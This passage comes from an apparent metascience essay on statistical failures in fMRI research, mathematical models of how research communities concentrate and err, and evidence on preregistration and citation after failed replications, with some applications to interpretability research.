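A permutation test avoids assumptions about the shape of the noise. To compare two groups, researchers repeatedly shuffle people between them at random, rerun the analysis and record the largest cluster. They accept a cluster in the unshuffled data only if it is larger than the largest cluster in 95% of the shuffles. This kept the error rate near 5% for these comparisons. The test sometimes failed when researchers analysed a single group, partly because large veins produced false signals in the same place in many people. *Cluster failure revisited*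 (Eklund, Knutsson and Nichols, 2018) brought the error rate down to 5% by cleaning these signals out of the data and testing for both increases and decreases.

Guillaume Flandin and Karl Friston, who work on SPM, replied in *Analysis of family-wise error rates in statistical parametric mapping* that the cluster method fails only with a lenient threshold for single voxels, and that this was already well known. The warning had clearly not reached everyone. In a sample of 480 studies, mostly from 2010 and 2011, the threshold depended heavily on the software's default:

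| Software | Default threshold | Studies | Used 0.01 or a more lenient threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPM | 0.001 | 298 | 9% |
| FSL | 0.01 | 68 | 78% |
| AFNI | none | 57 | 32% |

Other critics questioned the test itself. Mueller, Lepsien and colleagues (2017) pointed out that the results depend on the voxel size researchers choose when they fit brains to the template. Some objected that the pretend tasks were unrealistic or that every person had the same task schedule. Eklund and colleagues therefore ran new analyses with two pretend tasks and a different random schedule for each person, and the error rates were no lower.

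### From 40,000 papers to 3,500

The test became famous in June 2016, when the journal PNAS published it as *Cluster failure*, with about 3 million analyses. The paper said the results "question the validity of some 40,000 fMRI studies", and many news reports implied that all fMRI research was suspect. But 40,000 was roughly the total number of fMRI papers ever published.

Thomas Nichols, one of the paper's three authors, published a rough correction in the NISOx blog's *Errata for Cluster failure* (2016). He estimated that 80% of the 40,000 papers contained original data, that 59% of those corrected for multiple tests, and that 79% of those used clusters. This leaves about 15,000 papers. About 24% of them used a threshold of 0.01 or a more lenient one:

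40,000 × 0.80 × 0.59 × 0.79 × 0.24 ≈ 3,600

Nichols rounded the estimate of affected papers to 3,500. He had expected a higher number, but about 13,000 papers had used no statistical correction and so could not have used a faulty one. PNAS at first refused to print an erratum because it changed an interpretation rather than a fact, but later agreed. In 2018, Eklund and colleagues estimated that about 2,500 of 23,000 studies were affected.

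These are estimates of how many papers used the worst method, not how many reached false conclusions. A strong effect would probably survive a better analysis. Eklund and colleagues advised readers to be most sceptical of uncorrected results and of clusters that barely passed the 5% threshold. Nobody can check whether the results of most papers would survive, because researchers had published pictures of brains and lists of peaks but not the full statistical maps.

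The exaggerated number may have helped the correction by drawing attention to it. Discover Magazine's *Cluster Failure* notes that Eklund's group had published similar results years earlier without attracting wide attention. In 2012, for example, they found false positives in up to 70% of single-subject analyses run in SPM. But specialists responded to the preprint before the headlines appeared, and in December 2015 Stanford's *Big problems for common fMRI thresholding methods* called it required reading for all fMRI researchers.

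### Seventy teams and one dataset

Researchers can also reach different conclusions from the same data without using a faulty formula. In *Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams*, Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues (2020) gave 70 teams the scans of 108 people who had made risky decisions about gains and losses. Each team had up to 100 days to test nine hypotheses about activity in particular regions, and no two teams analysed the data in the same way.

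The share of teams reporting a significant result was 84% for one hypothesis, 6% for each of three others, and between 21% and 37% for the remaining five. On average, 20% of teams disagreed with the majority, out of a possible maximum of 50%. Readers cannot see this disagreement when a laboratory publishes only one analysis.

The researchers also ran prediction markets, in which people in the field bet on the share of teams that would report each positive result. Outsiders' bets implied an average of 69%, and bets by team members, who had analysed the data themselves, implied 60%. The actual average was about 28%.

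The teams' maps before thresholding agreed much more than their yes-or-no answers. Most were positively correlated, and combining them produced a consensus about which regions were active. *Go Figure* argues that people who cite the study usually leave this out. *The Failure of Blobology* adds that forcing teams to answer yes or no caused some of the disagreement.

This criticism is fair, but the teams' choice of threshold does not fully explain why their results differed. When Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues applied the same threshold and the same definition of each region to every map, the results still varied about as much. A small difference between two maps can put one just above a threshold and the other just below it. Some teams also made clear mistakes. Four used models that did not properly separate the response to larger gains from the response to the task in general, and their maps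 for two hypotheses showed the opposite pattern from most of the others.

Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues recommended that researchers share their full maps, data and code, and analyse complex data in several ways. Registering one analysis in advance stops a team from choosing whichever analysis gives the best result, but another team might have registered a different analysis.

### Strong correlations from selected voxels

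In 2009 Edward Vul and colleagues criticised a mistake that makes links between brain activity and personality look stronger than they are. Researchers searched the brain for voxels whose activity correlated with a trait, such as anxiety, and then reported how strong the correlation was in those voxels using data from the same people.

Suppose researchers study 25 people and select voxels whose correlation with anxiety passes p < 0.001. With so few people, only correlations stronger than about 0.62 pass. Even if none of 50,000 voxels is linked to anxiety, about 50 will pass by chance, and the paper will report correlations above 0.62 for all of them.

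A link found in selected voxels may still be real if researchers correct for the number of voxels, but they can't trust its apparent strength. They can avoid this problem by selecting voxels in one group of people and measuring the correlation in another. This requires no new software, but a laboratory with 25 volunteers has to split an already small sample.

### Inferring a feeling from a region

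In 2006, Russell Poldrack described a problem that larger samples don't fix. Researchers would observe activity in a region that earlier studies had linked to fear, and conclude that the people in their own study were afraid. Poldrack called this "reverse inference", and it is unreliable because most regions are active during many mental processes.

By Bayes' rule, the probability of fear given activity in the region is

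P(fear | active) = P(active | fear) P(fear) / P(active)

Suppose the region is active in 80% of tasks that cause fear and 40% of tasks that don't, and that one task in five causes fear. Then P(active) is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.48, and the probability of fear when the region is active is 0.16 / 0.48, or one third. Seeing the activity raises the probability of fear from 20% to 33%, which is some evidence but far from proof.

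Reverse inference, such as inferring fear from activity in a brain region, can suggest hypotheses. To test them, researchers need to know how often the region is active without fear, or to design an experiment in which fear and other explanations predict different results. A stricter statistical threshold doesn't help, because the activity may be real even when the person isn't afraid. Interpretability researchers face a similar problem when they name a latent after the texts that activate it most strongly, since it may also respond to other kinds of text.

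### Too few people

In 2013 Katherine Button and colleagues drew attention to low statistical power throughout neuroscience. Their team included John Ioannidis, Jonathan Flint and Marcus Munafò, who had all worked on the reliability of genetic studies or of research in general. For each of 730 studies in 49 meta-analyses, they calculated the power to detect the effect that its meta-analysis had estimated. Replication Index's *Power Failure in Neuroscience* (2014) reports that the median was 21%.

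Hughes (2013), in *Power failure*, wrote that such low power puts the odds of an average new finding being true at 50-50 or lower. The formula that Ioannidis applied to published research gives even odds at 21% power if researchers test about four false hypotheses for every true one, but nobody knows the real ratio. Publication bias also inflates the effects in many meta-analyses, so the true power may have been even lower. However, the 21% figure is a median for neuroscience as a whole and may not fit brain imaging.

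The paper had 1,760 citations by July 2017, according to *Is Neuroscience Underpowered?* (Neuroskeptic, 2017). But samples stayed small. In September 2021, the median study on OpenNeuro, a public archive of brain imaging data, had 23 participants.

In *Reproducible brain-wide association studies require thousands of individuals* (2022), Marek, Tervo-Clemmens and colleagues measured how many people a study needs to link differences between brains to differences in behaviour. They used three public datasets totalling about 50,000 people and compared measures such as the thickness of the brain's outer layer with intelligence test scores and psychiatric symptoms.

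The median correlation was 0.01 in strength. Only 1% of correlations were stronger than 0.06, and the strongest to replicate in other people was 0.16. For a small correlation r, the number of people required for an 80% chance of detecting it at p < 0.05 is roughly

n ≈ (2.8 / r)²

A study needs about 2,200 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of r = 0.06, which matches the figure Marek and colleagues report. After correcting for the number of tests, they needed 9,500 people. A study of 25 people has an 80% chance of detecting a correlation only if it is above about 0.5.

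Chance can easily produce a strong correlation in a small sample. With 25 people, estimates of the same correlation varied by about 0.5 in either direction, so two laboratories could honestly report opposite results. In samples of fewer than 500 people, statistically significant correlations replicated only about 5% of the time.

Correcting for multiple tests, the remedy for the salmon's false positives, could not compensate for samples that were too small, and it made replication less likely. In a small study, only the correlations most inflated by chance pass a strict threshold, and these tend to shrink in new data.

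Some brain imaging studies don't need thousands of people, and Marek and colleagues didn't claim otherwise. Researchers can map the average person's response to a task with about 25 people. They can also learn a lot from a few people by scanning them repeatedly, or by studying how an injury or treatment changes the brain. These effects are often much stronger than the link between ordinary brain differences and traits such as anxiety.

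### Designs that need fewer people

Spisak, Bingel and Wager (2023), in *Multivariate BWAS can be replicable with moderate sample sizes*, agreed that testing one brain feature at a time requires large samples, but disagreed about models that combine many features to predict a trait. Marek and colleagues had first measured these models' accuracy on the same people they used to fit them, which is closely related to the mistake Vul had criticised. When Spisak and colleagues shuffled the trait scores so that there was nothing to predict, this procedure still gave a correlation of about 0.5.

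They avoided the inflation with cross-validation, fitting the model to some people and testing it on others. They also used a different type of model, and needed only 75 to 500 people for replicable results on five of six traits. One of the five was age, which is much easier to predict from a brain than most psychological traits. The data also came from young adults on a single scanner, with unusually long scans, so many laboratories would probably need larger samples.

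Researchers can also choose participants more carefully. Kang, Seidlitz and colleagues (2024), in *Study design features increase replicability in brain-wide association studies*, tested this by drawing different samples from UK Biobank. To reliably detect the link between age and grey matter volume, they needed about 200 people when most were near the middle of the age range, but fewer than 100 when most were near the extremes. In another dataset, scanning each person a second time more than doubled the standardised size of the effect. Links with behaviour are usually much weaker than links with age, so studies of behaviour may still need large samples even with these methods.

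Scanning people for longer also improves predictions. Ooi, Orban and colleagues (2025), in *Longer scans boost prediction and cut costs in brain-wide association studies*, predicted people's cognitive scores from their brain scans. With 200 people scanned for 14 minutes each, the correlation between predicted and actual scores was 0.33. Scanning the same number of people for 58 minutes raised it to 0.40, while scanning 700 people for 14 minutes raised it to 0.45. But recruiting each extra person costs money, and on average 30-minute scans achieved the same accuracy as 10-minute scans for 22% less.

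### Why researchers fixed the software first

Eklund and colleagues could expose the fault without scanning anyone because the 1000 Functional Connectomes Project had released a large collection of resting scans in 2010. They used these scans in their 2012 test and again in 2015. For most of fMRI's history, the cost of scanning had discouraged tests on real scans, and researchers had usually checked their methods on simulated data, which could not easily reproduce the noise of a living brain. Eklund's group also published its code, so critics could repeat the test on the same scans.

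The fault was easier to correct because three software packages, SPM, FSL and AFNI, accounted for 88% of the 480 studies in the threshold sample. Changes to these packages could therefore reach most of the field. By 2018 AFNI had added a more realistic noise model and a permutation test, and permutation tools were available for all three packages. Researchers could adopt these methods without changing their scanner, volunteers or research question.

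Marek's result was much harder for a small laboratory to accept. Scanner time costs about $1,000 an hour, so scanning 25 people for an hour each costs $25,000, and scanning 2,200 costs $2.2 million. A laboratory that can't afford this must use someone else's data, join a consortium or study a different question. Large public cohorts have made the first option realistic. Marek and colleagues used data from 35,735 people in UK Biobank, 11,874 children in the Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development study and 1,200 people in the Human Connectome Project.

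Attractive findings also slowed the move to larger samples. Small studies that found significant links between brains and personality exaggerated the strength of those links, as had happened in candidate gene research. Researchers who used the published effects to choose the sample size for a new study would again conclude that a few dozen people were enough.

### Practice in 2025 and 2026

Researchers now have much better tools but have adopted them unevenly. Of the 64 teams whose maps Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues analysed, 48 still used formula-based corrections and 14 used methods such as permutation tests. Formula-based corrections can be acceptable with a strict threshold for single voxels, so these numbers do not show how many teams made an error.

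Recent projects make it easier to see how much a result depends on the analysis. *HCP Multi-Pipeline* (Germani, Fromont and colleagues, 2025) provides the results of 24 typical analyses of 1,080 people, including group results for 1,000 samples of 50. *Statistical inference for same data meta-analysis in neuroimaging multiverse analyzes* develops ways to combine many analyses of one dataset, using maps from 55 of the 70 teams. Its methods assume that every analysis is valid, so researchers still have to find and remove mistakes like those some of the teams made.

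Researchers now commonly reuse data to avoid the cost of scanning, but this limits the questions they can ask. *On the validity of fMRI mega-analyses using data processed with different pipelines* points out that large cohorts often cover only a few brain functions. Researchers can instead pool smaller studies from archives such as OpenNeuro, though laboratories may have processed their data differently.

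In personality research, which Vul criticized, the editorial *An emerging field with bright prospects* says that cost no longer makes small samples almost unavoidable, but argues that not every study of individual differences needs thousands of people. *Replication challenges in linking personality to resting-state functional connectomics* reports a failed attempt to replicate a link between personality and patterns of brain connectivity, but does not conclude that no link exists. It recommends caution when testing the whole brain and suggests testing one or a few summary measures instead.

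## Mathematical models of how research communities concentrate and err

Psychiatric geneticists and brain imagers were mostly honest and capable, and many had heard the warnings about their methods. Philosophers and scientists have built mathematical models of how a community of such people can still concentrate on one method or accept a false claim. They have rarely fitted these models to data from real fields, so the models can show that a mechanism would cause a mistake under certain assumptions, but not that it caused any particular mistake.

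### Dividing researchers between two methods

*The Division of Cognitive Labor* (Kitcher, 1990) describes a fictional group of chemists trying to find the structure of an important molecule. They can use X-ray crystallography, or they can guess and build models. Everyone agrees that crystallography gives each chemist the better chance, so they all use it, and they have still not found the structure.

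In the model, the chance that a method succeeds depends on n, the number of people working on it. One version is

P(n) = p(1 − e^(−kn))

where p is the method's chance with unlimited staff and k measures how quickly extra people help. Each new person adds less than the one before. Kitcher assumes that at most one method can succeed, that everyone knows the chances, and that people can recognise a correct answer when they have one.

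Suppose 20 researchers can choose between method A, which succeeds with probability 0.6(1 − 0.8ⁿ), and method B, which succeeds with probability 0.3(1 − 0.8ⁿ).

| People on A | People on B | Chance that A succeeds | Chance that B succeeds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 0.59 | 0 | 0.59 |
| 19 | 1 | 0.59 | 0.06 | 0.65 |
| 15 | 5 | 0.58 | 0.20 | 0.78 |
| 12 | 8 | 0.56 | 0.25 | 0.81 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.54 | 0.27 | 0.80 |

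The twentieth person on A adds less than 0.002 to the total, while the first person on B adds 0.06. The best split is 12 people on A and 8 on B. But even then, A is more than twice as likely as B to succeed, so anyone who only wants to work on the one more likely to succeed joins A, and the total ends up at 0.59.

Ambition can improve the community's chance of success by spreading researchers across methods. Suppose whoever solves the problem wins a prize, and everyone using the successful method is equally likely to win it. Researchers then have a reason to avoid crowded methods. With the numbers above, nobody gains by switching once 15 people are on A and 5 on B. A person on A has a 3.9% chance of the prize and would have 3.7% after switching to B, while a person on B has 4.0% and would have 3.6% after switching to A. The community's chance of success is then 0.78, close to the best possible.

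Prizes work less well if a method needs a critical mass of people. Kitcher also considers returns that start slowly, speed up and then level off at m people:

P(n) = p(3n² − 2n³/m) / m²

Let m be 8 for both methods, with p still 0.6 and 0.3. Twenty people could staff both methods fully and have a 0.9 chance of success. But if all of them start on A, each has a 3% chance of the prize, and moving to B alone would lower a person's chance to 1.3%. If three people move together, each has a 3.2% chance, and others then gain by following until six people are on B. Kitcher concludes that laboratory directors who can move several people at once may make a community more flexible.

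The prize model predicts that interpretability researchers will start to leave a method as it gets crowded, even if they still think it is the most promising. It also predicts that whole teams will move together when the alternative needs a critical mass of researchers. Testing these predictions would require records of who switched methods and when.

The models' assumption that people can recognise success is the one that fits interpretability worst. A researcher could earn a publication or a job from a dictionary of a model's features without anyone knowing whether it was right. If hundreds of people can win such rewards at once, crowding into one approach doesn't reduce each person's share much, so ambition no longer leads researchers to spread out across different approaches.

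### When everyone sees the same bad luck

*The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (Zollman, 2007) examines how widely researchers should share their results. In the opening example, four medical researchers choose between a familiar treatment and a new one. They put the probability that the new one is better at 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66. Each uses the treatment that seems better, so two of them try the new one.

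The new treatment is better, but both researchers who try it happen to get discouraging results. Each such result has a probability of 0.4 if the new treatment is better and 0.6 if it is worse. When all four researchers hear about both results, each multiplies the odds in favour of the new treatment by (0.4/0.6)², or 4/9. Even the most optimistic drops from 0.66 to 0.46, so all four now use the familiar treatment. They learn nothing about the new treatment by using the familiar one, so they never find out that they were wrong.

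The chance of two discouraging results is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%. If the optimist had not heard about the colleague's result, the optimist's estimate would have fallen only to about 0.56, and the trials would have continued.

Zollman then simulated groups of various sizes. Researchers who shared results with only two neighbours in a ring found the better treatment more often than researchers who shared with everyone, but they took much longer. A 2010 version of the model showed that strong initial beliefs can also protect a group, because researchers who hold them don't give up on a treatment after one run of bad luck.

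The benefit of sharing less shrinks quickly as the difference between treatments grows. In the original simulations, the treatments worked 50% and 50.1% of the time. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) tested larger differences, with ten researchers who each ran 1,000 trials per round. The ring's advantage was less than two percentage points when the better treatment worked 51% of the time, and it had disappeared at 52.5%.

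Larger groups also benefit less from limited sharing. With 100 researchers and the original success rates, full sharing led to the better treatment in 99.12% of simulations and took an average of 20 rounds, while the ring always succeeded but took 1,977 rounds. Rosenstock and colleagues conclude that sharing less helps only when the group is small, each batch of data is small and the methods are nearly equal. Even then, they think it is better to require more data before a decision or to have some people keep testing the unpopular option. They also say that nobody knows which real communities resemble which settings of the model.

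In the 2007 model, a group that adopts a worse method keeps collecting honest evidence about it and always drops it in the end. The model doesn't explain why interpretability researchers put so much work into sparse autoencoders, because in 2024 they were mostly collecting reconstruction scores, which were poor evidence of usefulness.

The model is more relevant to the period after March 2025, when a widely read negative result could have made people abandon dictionaries too early. If that happened, new tests of dictionaries should have become rare soon after, and later work should show that the method was better than it seemed. Interpretability has hundreds of researchers, which makes premature abandonment less likely. But the two main probing studies were not fully independent, so the field had fewer separate tests than papers.

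### Selection for quick results

Careless methods can also spread because they produce papers faster. Smaldino and McElreath (2016), in *The Natural Selection of Bad Science*, simulated 100 laboratories that never cheat and never deliberately lower their standards. Each has a power W and a level of effort e between 1 and 100. Effort reduces the false positive rate α, but it also reduces h, the chance that the laboratory starts a new study in a given round:

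α = W / (1 + (1 − W)e)

h = 1 − 0.2 log₁₀ e

One in ten new hypotheses is true. Journals publish every positive result about a new hypothesis and no negative ones. For a laboratory with a power of 0.8 that tests only new hypotheses, this gives:

| Effort | False positive rate | Studies per round | Papers per round | Share of papers that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 0.05 | 0.63 | 0.08 | 36% |
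| 15 | 0.20 | 0.77 | 0.20 | 69% |
| 1 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 88% |

Cutting effort from 75 to 15 makes a laboratory about 2.5 times as productive, mainly because more of its studies give a publishable result.

In Smaldino and McElreath's model, one of the older laboratories closes at the end of each round, and the most successful of ten randomly chosen laboratories founds a new one. The new laboratory inherits its founder's methods with small random changes. When power was held fixed and effort could change, effort declined over the generations and false discoveries became more common.

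They then added replication under favorable conditions. Journals published every replication, and a laboratory whose finding failed to replicate lost 100 times what it had gained by publishing it. Even when half of all studies were replications, effort still fell to its minimum, though more slowly. Replication could make careful laboratories more successful on average, but a few careless ones escaped detection by luck and had the best records of all, which counted most when new laboratories formed.

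As evidence that something similar happens in real science, Smaldino and McElreath collected 44 reviews of statistical power in the social and behavioural sciences, covering 1960 to 2011. The average power to detect a small effect was 0.24, with no sign of improvement despite decades of complaints. The model would predict this, but the cost of recruiting more participants could also have kept studies small.

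Stewart and Plotkin (2020), in *The natural selection of good science*, reached a more hopeful conclusion with a model in which laboratories can also spend effort on theory to pick hypotheses that are more likely to be true. Having that choice led to better science than giving every laboratory the better hypotheses without that effort. The decline in the earlier model therefore depends partly on what laboratories can do to get positive results.

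In *More Papers, Not More Output*, Leibel (2026) tested the related idea that researchers are producing more papers than they used to. The study covered more than 200,000 early-career researchers in five fields between 1996 and 2024. Recent cohorts had their names on more papers, but they also had more co-authors. After Leibel divided the credit for each paper among its authors, output was stable or falling in every field. This is evidence against the idea that competition has forced each researcher to produce more. It doesn't rule out selection for weak methods, because the study didn't measure quality and papers may now take more work. The study also didn't cover computer science.

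If selection for output operates in interpretability, authors who use weak baselines should publish more, get more of the jobs and train students who also use weak baselines. Someone could test this by grading the baselines in several hundred papers and following the authors' careers.

The process this explanation describes seems too slow for interpretability research. A simulated laboratory lasts about 100 rounds, and the simulations ran for a million, or about 10,000 laboratory lifetimes. Sparse autoencoders went from their first use on language models to DeepMind's cutback in under two years, less time than most doctorates take. Smaldino and McElreath point out that copying successful colleagues would speed up the process, but in such a young field copying would have to account for nearly all of the effect.

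### Failures that nobody publishes

A false claim can become an accepted fact even if most tests of it come out negative. *Publication bias and the canonization of false facts* (Nissen, Magidson and colleagues, 2016) models a community that tests one claim repeatedly. A test of a true claim comes out positive with probability 1 − β, and a test of a false claim with probability α. Journals publish every positive result but only a fraction ρ of the negative ones. Readers update their beliefs as though every result had been published, until they are almost certain either that the claim is true or that it is false.

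Each published positive result multiplies readers' odds that the claim is true by (1 − β)/α, and each published negative result multiplies them by β/(1 − α). With β = 0.2 and α = 0.05, these factors are 16 and 0.21.

If the claim is false and researchers test it 1,000 times, they get about 50 positive results and 950 negative ones. If journals publish all the positive results and 5% of the negative ones, readers see 50 positive papers and about 48 negative ones. A positive paper multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 16, and a negative paper multiplies them by 0.21. One of each therefore multiplies the odds by about 3.4, so confidence in the false claim keeps rising. A reader who starts at 50% will typically pass 99.9% after about a dozen papers, drawn from more than a hundred experiments. If journals publish 20% of the negative results, readers see 190 of them and confidence falls.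 The tipping point is a little below 10%.

When tests are less accurate, a field needs to publish more of its negative results. Nissen and colleagues find that when tests miss 40% of true effects, a false claim is likely to be accepted under strict standards of proof unless negative results are at least 20% as likely to be published as positive ones.

Real publication rates for negative results can be about this low. Nissen and colleagues cite a study of antidepressant trials registered with the US drug regulator. Researchers published 37 of the 38 positive trials. Of the 24 negative trials, they published only three as negative and presented another five as positive.

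Demanding stronger proof before accepting a claim doesn't always help. If the average paper pushes readers in the wrong direction, requiring more papers pushes them further that way. Journals can help much more by publishing negative results more readily as a claim gains acceptance, because a failure is then more surprising. Nissen and colleagues found that this greatly reduced the number of false claims that became accepted. They note that their model leaves out some ways science corrects itself, such as researchers losing interest in a doubtful claim or noticing that it conflicts with other things they know.

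For interpretability, the model predicts that early papers on a method will be mostly positive and that negative ones will become common only after the method is famous. The history of sparse autoencoders roughly fits this pattern, but the same pattern would appear if researchers simply tested a method harder as it matured. Testing the model would require knowing what share of failed projects people write up, which is unknown. A training programme such as MATS could estimate this share by listing every project its students started and checking which ones were written up publicly. The share might be higher than in medicine, because a forum post takes less work than a journal article.

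A false claim can sometimes win acceptance even when journals publish every negative result, if tests of the claim come out positive 25% of the time but readers believe the rate is 5%. This result may matter more for interpretability. Readers of early papers on sparse autoencoders were in a similar position if they took a good interpretability score as strong evidence, since dictionaries with random parts later scored nearly as well.

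### Tools that travel

These models all treat a method as an abstract option and leave out the practical work of adopting it. Fujimura (1988) studied that work, without equations, in *The Molecular Biological Bandwagon in Cancer Research*. She describes how the theory that cancer is caused by changes in certain genes, called oncogenes, spread together with standard recombinant DNA techniques for cutting and copying genes. Laboratories with quite different interests could adopt this "standardized" package and use it on problems they knew how to tackle, which helped oncogene research grow quickly.

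A bandwagon can form around a true theory. Oncogenes are real, and some cancer drugs now target the proteins they produce. Fast growth shows that a package is easy to adopt, but not whether its theory is true.

Sparse autoencoders came in a similar package, with superposition as the theory, free dictionaries and software as the tools, and many problems small enough for a student. If Fujimura's account applies, research on sparse autoencoders should have grown more closely in step with tool releases than with new evidence. Researchers should also be slow to leave the approach until they have another package just as easy to use. Psychiatric geneticists behaved roughly like this when genotyping chips gave them an alternative to candidate genes, but that is a single case whose outcome is already known.

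Newer interpretability methods offer a fairer test because nobody yet knows how far they will spread. If ease of adoption matters most, the Jacobian lens should spread faster among outside researchers than natural language autoencoders, which take more compute, even if the lens proves less useful.

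## Measured effects of publication rules, funding rules and failed replications

In the model by Nissen and colleagues, a community accepts fewer false claims if its journals publish more negative results. Changes to publication rules in psychology and medicine allow a rough check of this. Researchers have also measured how a paper's citations change after a replication fails. Nearly all of this evidence is observational, so other changes may explain part of the measured effects.

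### Accepting papers before the results exist

A registered report is a paper that a journal accepts before the researchers collect any data. As *Practical routes to preregistration* (2025) explains, researchers submit their hypotheses, methods and analysis plan, and reviewers decide whether the study could answer a worthwhile question. If the journal accepts the proposal, it commits to publishing the paper whatever the results, as long as the researchers follow the proposal. The journal *Cortex* launched the format in 2013, and over 300 journals have adopted it.

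*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers but only 44% of the registered reports.

Publication bias could explain the whole gap only if it were extreme. Suppose researchers who write ordinary papers also find support for 44% of their hypotheses, and journals publish all the positive studies. To reach 96%, journals would have to publish only about 1 in 30 of the negative ones. Other causes probably contribute. Researchers can adjust an analysis until it gives a positive result, or present an unexpected finding as the one they predicted. They may also choose the registered format for claims they already doubt, in which case the rule did not cause part of the gap.

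In ordinary preregistration, researchers also publish a plan in advance, but journal editors see the results before deciding whether to publish the paper. *Preregistration in practice* (van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, 2023) compared 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 matched studies on similar topics that were not preregistered. On average, 69% of the results in the preregistered studies were positive, compared with 68% in the others. The preregistered studies had larger samples, with a median of 216 people compared with 116.

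This suggests that the journal's early commitment to publish matters more than the public plan, but the two studies are hard to compare. Scheel and colleagues judged one hypothesis per paper and counted partial support as positive, while van den Akker and colleagues counted nearly all the results. The method clearly affects the rate of positive results, which for ordinary papers was 96% in the first study and 68% in the second.

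*Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* describes a study in which 353 researchers rated 29 registered reports and 57 ordinary papers on similar topics. They rated the registered reports much higher for rigour and found no difference in novelty or creativity, although some researchers worry that fixing a plan in advance leads to dull work. The higher rigour ratings may partly reflect more careful researchers choosing the format, but half of the pairs shared a lead author or a journal, which reduces this problem.

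### Registering clinical trials

Medicine has a longer record with a similar rule. Since about 2000, researchers have increasingly had to register clinical trials publicly and name the main outcome in advance. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI). Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published later. Researchers had registered all of the later trials before publication and none of the earlier ones.

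Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on a measure of heart health other than their main outcome, which supports registration as the cause. If the investigators had been free to choose their main outcome after seeing the results, they could have reported success in about half of their trials, almost as often as before 2000.

But heart patients' usual care also improved, which left less room for a new treatment to help, and the institute became more involved in designing trials. Kaplan and Irvin say their study can't show that registration caused the decline.

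Another possible explanation is that later trials set themselves harder goals. It is easier to lower someone's blood pressure than to prevent a heart attack. Kaplan and Irvin list each trial's main outcome, and sorting the trials roughly by type gives:

| Main outcome | Positive before 2000 | Positive from 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical events, such as death, stroke or heart attack | 7 of 14 | 1 of 21 |
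| Intermediate measures, such as blood pressure or artery width | 10 of 16 | 1 of 4 |

Later trials more often tried to reduce clinical events, which is a harder goal. But success also became much rarer among trials with that goal, so the shift explains only a small part of the decline.

Comparisons of registered and unregistered trials from the same period give mixed results. *Adherence to the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors' (ICMJE) prospective registration policy* found favourable results in 89% of unregistered trials and 64% of registered ones, among recent trials in ten leading US specialty journals. But *Association of trial registration with the results and conclusions of published trials* (Rasmussen, Lee and Bero, 2009) found registered trials of new cancer drugs just as favourable as unregistered ones. *Trial registration as a safeguard against outcome reporting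 bias and spin?* found a significant main result in 53% of registered acupuncture trials and 56% of unregistered ones. Registration may have little effect if nobody compares the finished paper with the registered plan.

A 2007 US law made registration compulsory for many drug trials. *Association of the FDA Amendment Act with trial registration* studied trials of diabetes and heart drugs approved between 2005 and 2014. Researchers published 95% of the positive trials and 68% of the negative or unclear ones before the law, and 97% and 100% after it. However, the 100% represents only seven trials, and the study left out drugs that failed to win approval.

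### Citations after a failed replication

Publishing negative results helps only if other researchers notice them. Hardwicke, Szűcs and colleagues (2021), in *Citation Patterns Following a Strongly Contradictory Replication Result*, looked at four psychological findings that large replications had contradicted. The best known is ego depletion, the idea that using self-control leaves people with less of it for a while. The classic 1998 experiment had 67 participants and reported an effect of about two standard deviations. In 2016, 23 laboratories tested 2,141 people and found an effect of 0.04 standard deviations.

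The replication hardly changed how researchers cited the 1998 paper. The share of citing articles that used it favourably was 79% before and 77% after. In 2019, only 18% of the articles that cited it also cited the replication. Psychologists responded more to the failed replication of a study on whether facial expressions affect emotions. The share of favourable citations fell from 88% to 78%, and by 2019, 41% of citing articles mentioned the replication.

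Some researchers had reasons to keep believing an original finding after a replication failed. The ego depletion replication, for example, used a different task from the 1998 experiment. Of 60 articles that cited both an original study and its replication but still favoured the original, 31 explicitly defended the original, mostly on the grounds that the replication had used different methods or conditions. Few of the defenders were the original researchers or their known collaborators, so personal loyalty explains little of the resistance.

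Larger studies also find weak effects. *Is Psychological Science Self-Correcting?* (von Hippel, 2022) tracked citations of 98 papers from 2008 whose replications were all published in 2015. Failed replications reduced citations of the original papers by 5–9% relative to successful ones, but the difference was not statistically significant. Fewer than 3% of the articles that cited the originals also cited the replications. *The Effect of Replications on Citation Patterns* (Schafmeister, 2021) also found little change, but it used 95 replications from the same project, so it adds little independent evidence.

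In *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology* (2023), Clark, Connor and Isch compared the citations of 228 papers before and after each failed to replicate, allowing for the usual rise and fall as papers age. They estimated that citations fell by 14% on average, from about 24 a year to 21, and that the decline grew with time. This is the best evidence that failed replications have some effect on citations. However, psychologists were also becoming more sceptical of small studies in these years, so some of the decline might have happened anyway.

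A better-known paper, *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones* (Serra-Garcia and Gneezy, 2021), seems to show the opposite. Times Higher Education reports that, based on 80 replications, papers that failed to replicate received 16 more citations a year than papers that succeeded. But Clark and colleagues point out that the failed papers were also cited more before anyone tried to replicate them. A likely reason is that surprising claims attract attention and are also more often wrong. Only 12% of the citations after a failure acknowledged it.

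Citations measure belief imperfectly, because researchers also cite papers for their methods or out of habit. Still, the method Hardwicke and colleagues used would suit interpretability. A researcher could collect new papers that cite *Towards Monosemanticity*, count how many also cite the negative results of early 2025, and count how many of the others give a reason to expect a better outcome.

### Concessions and funerals

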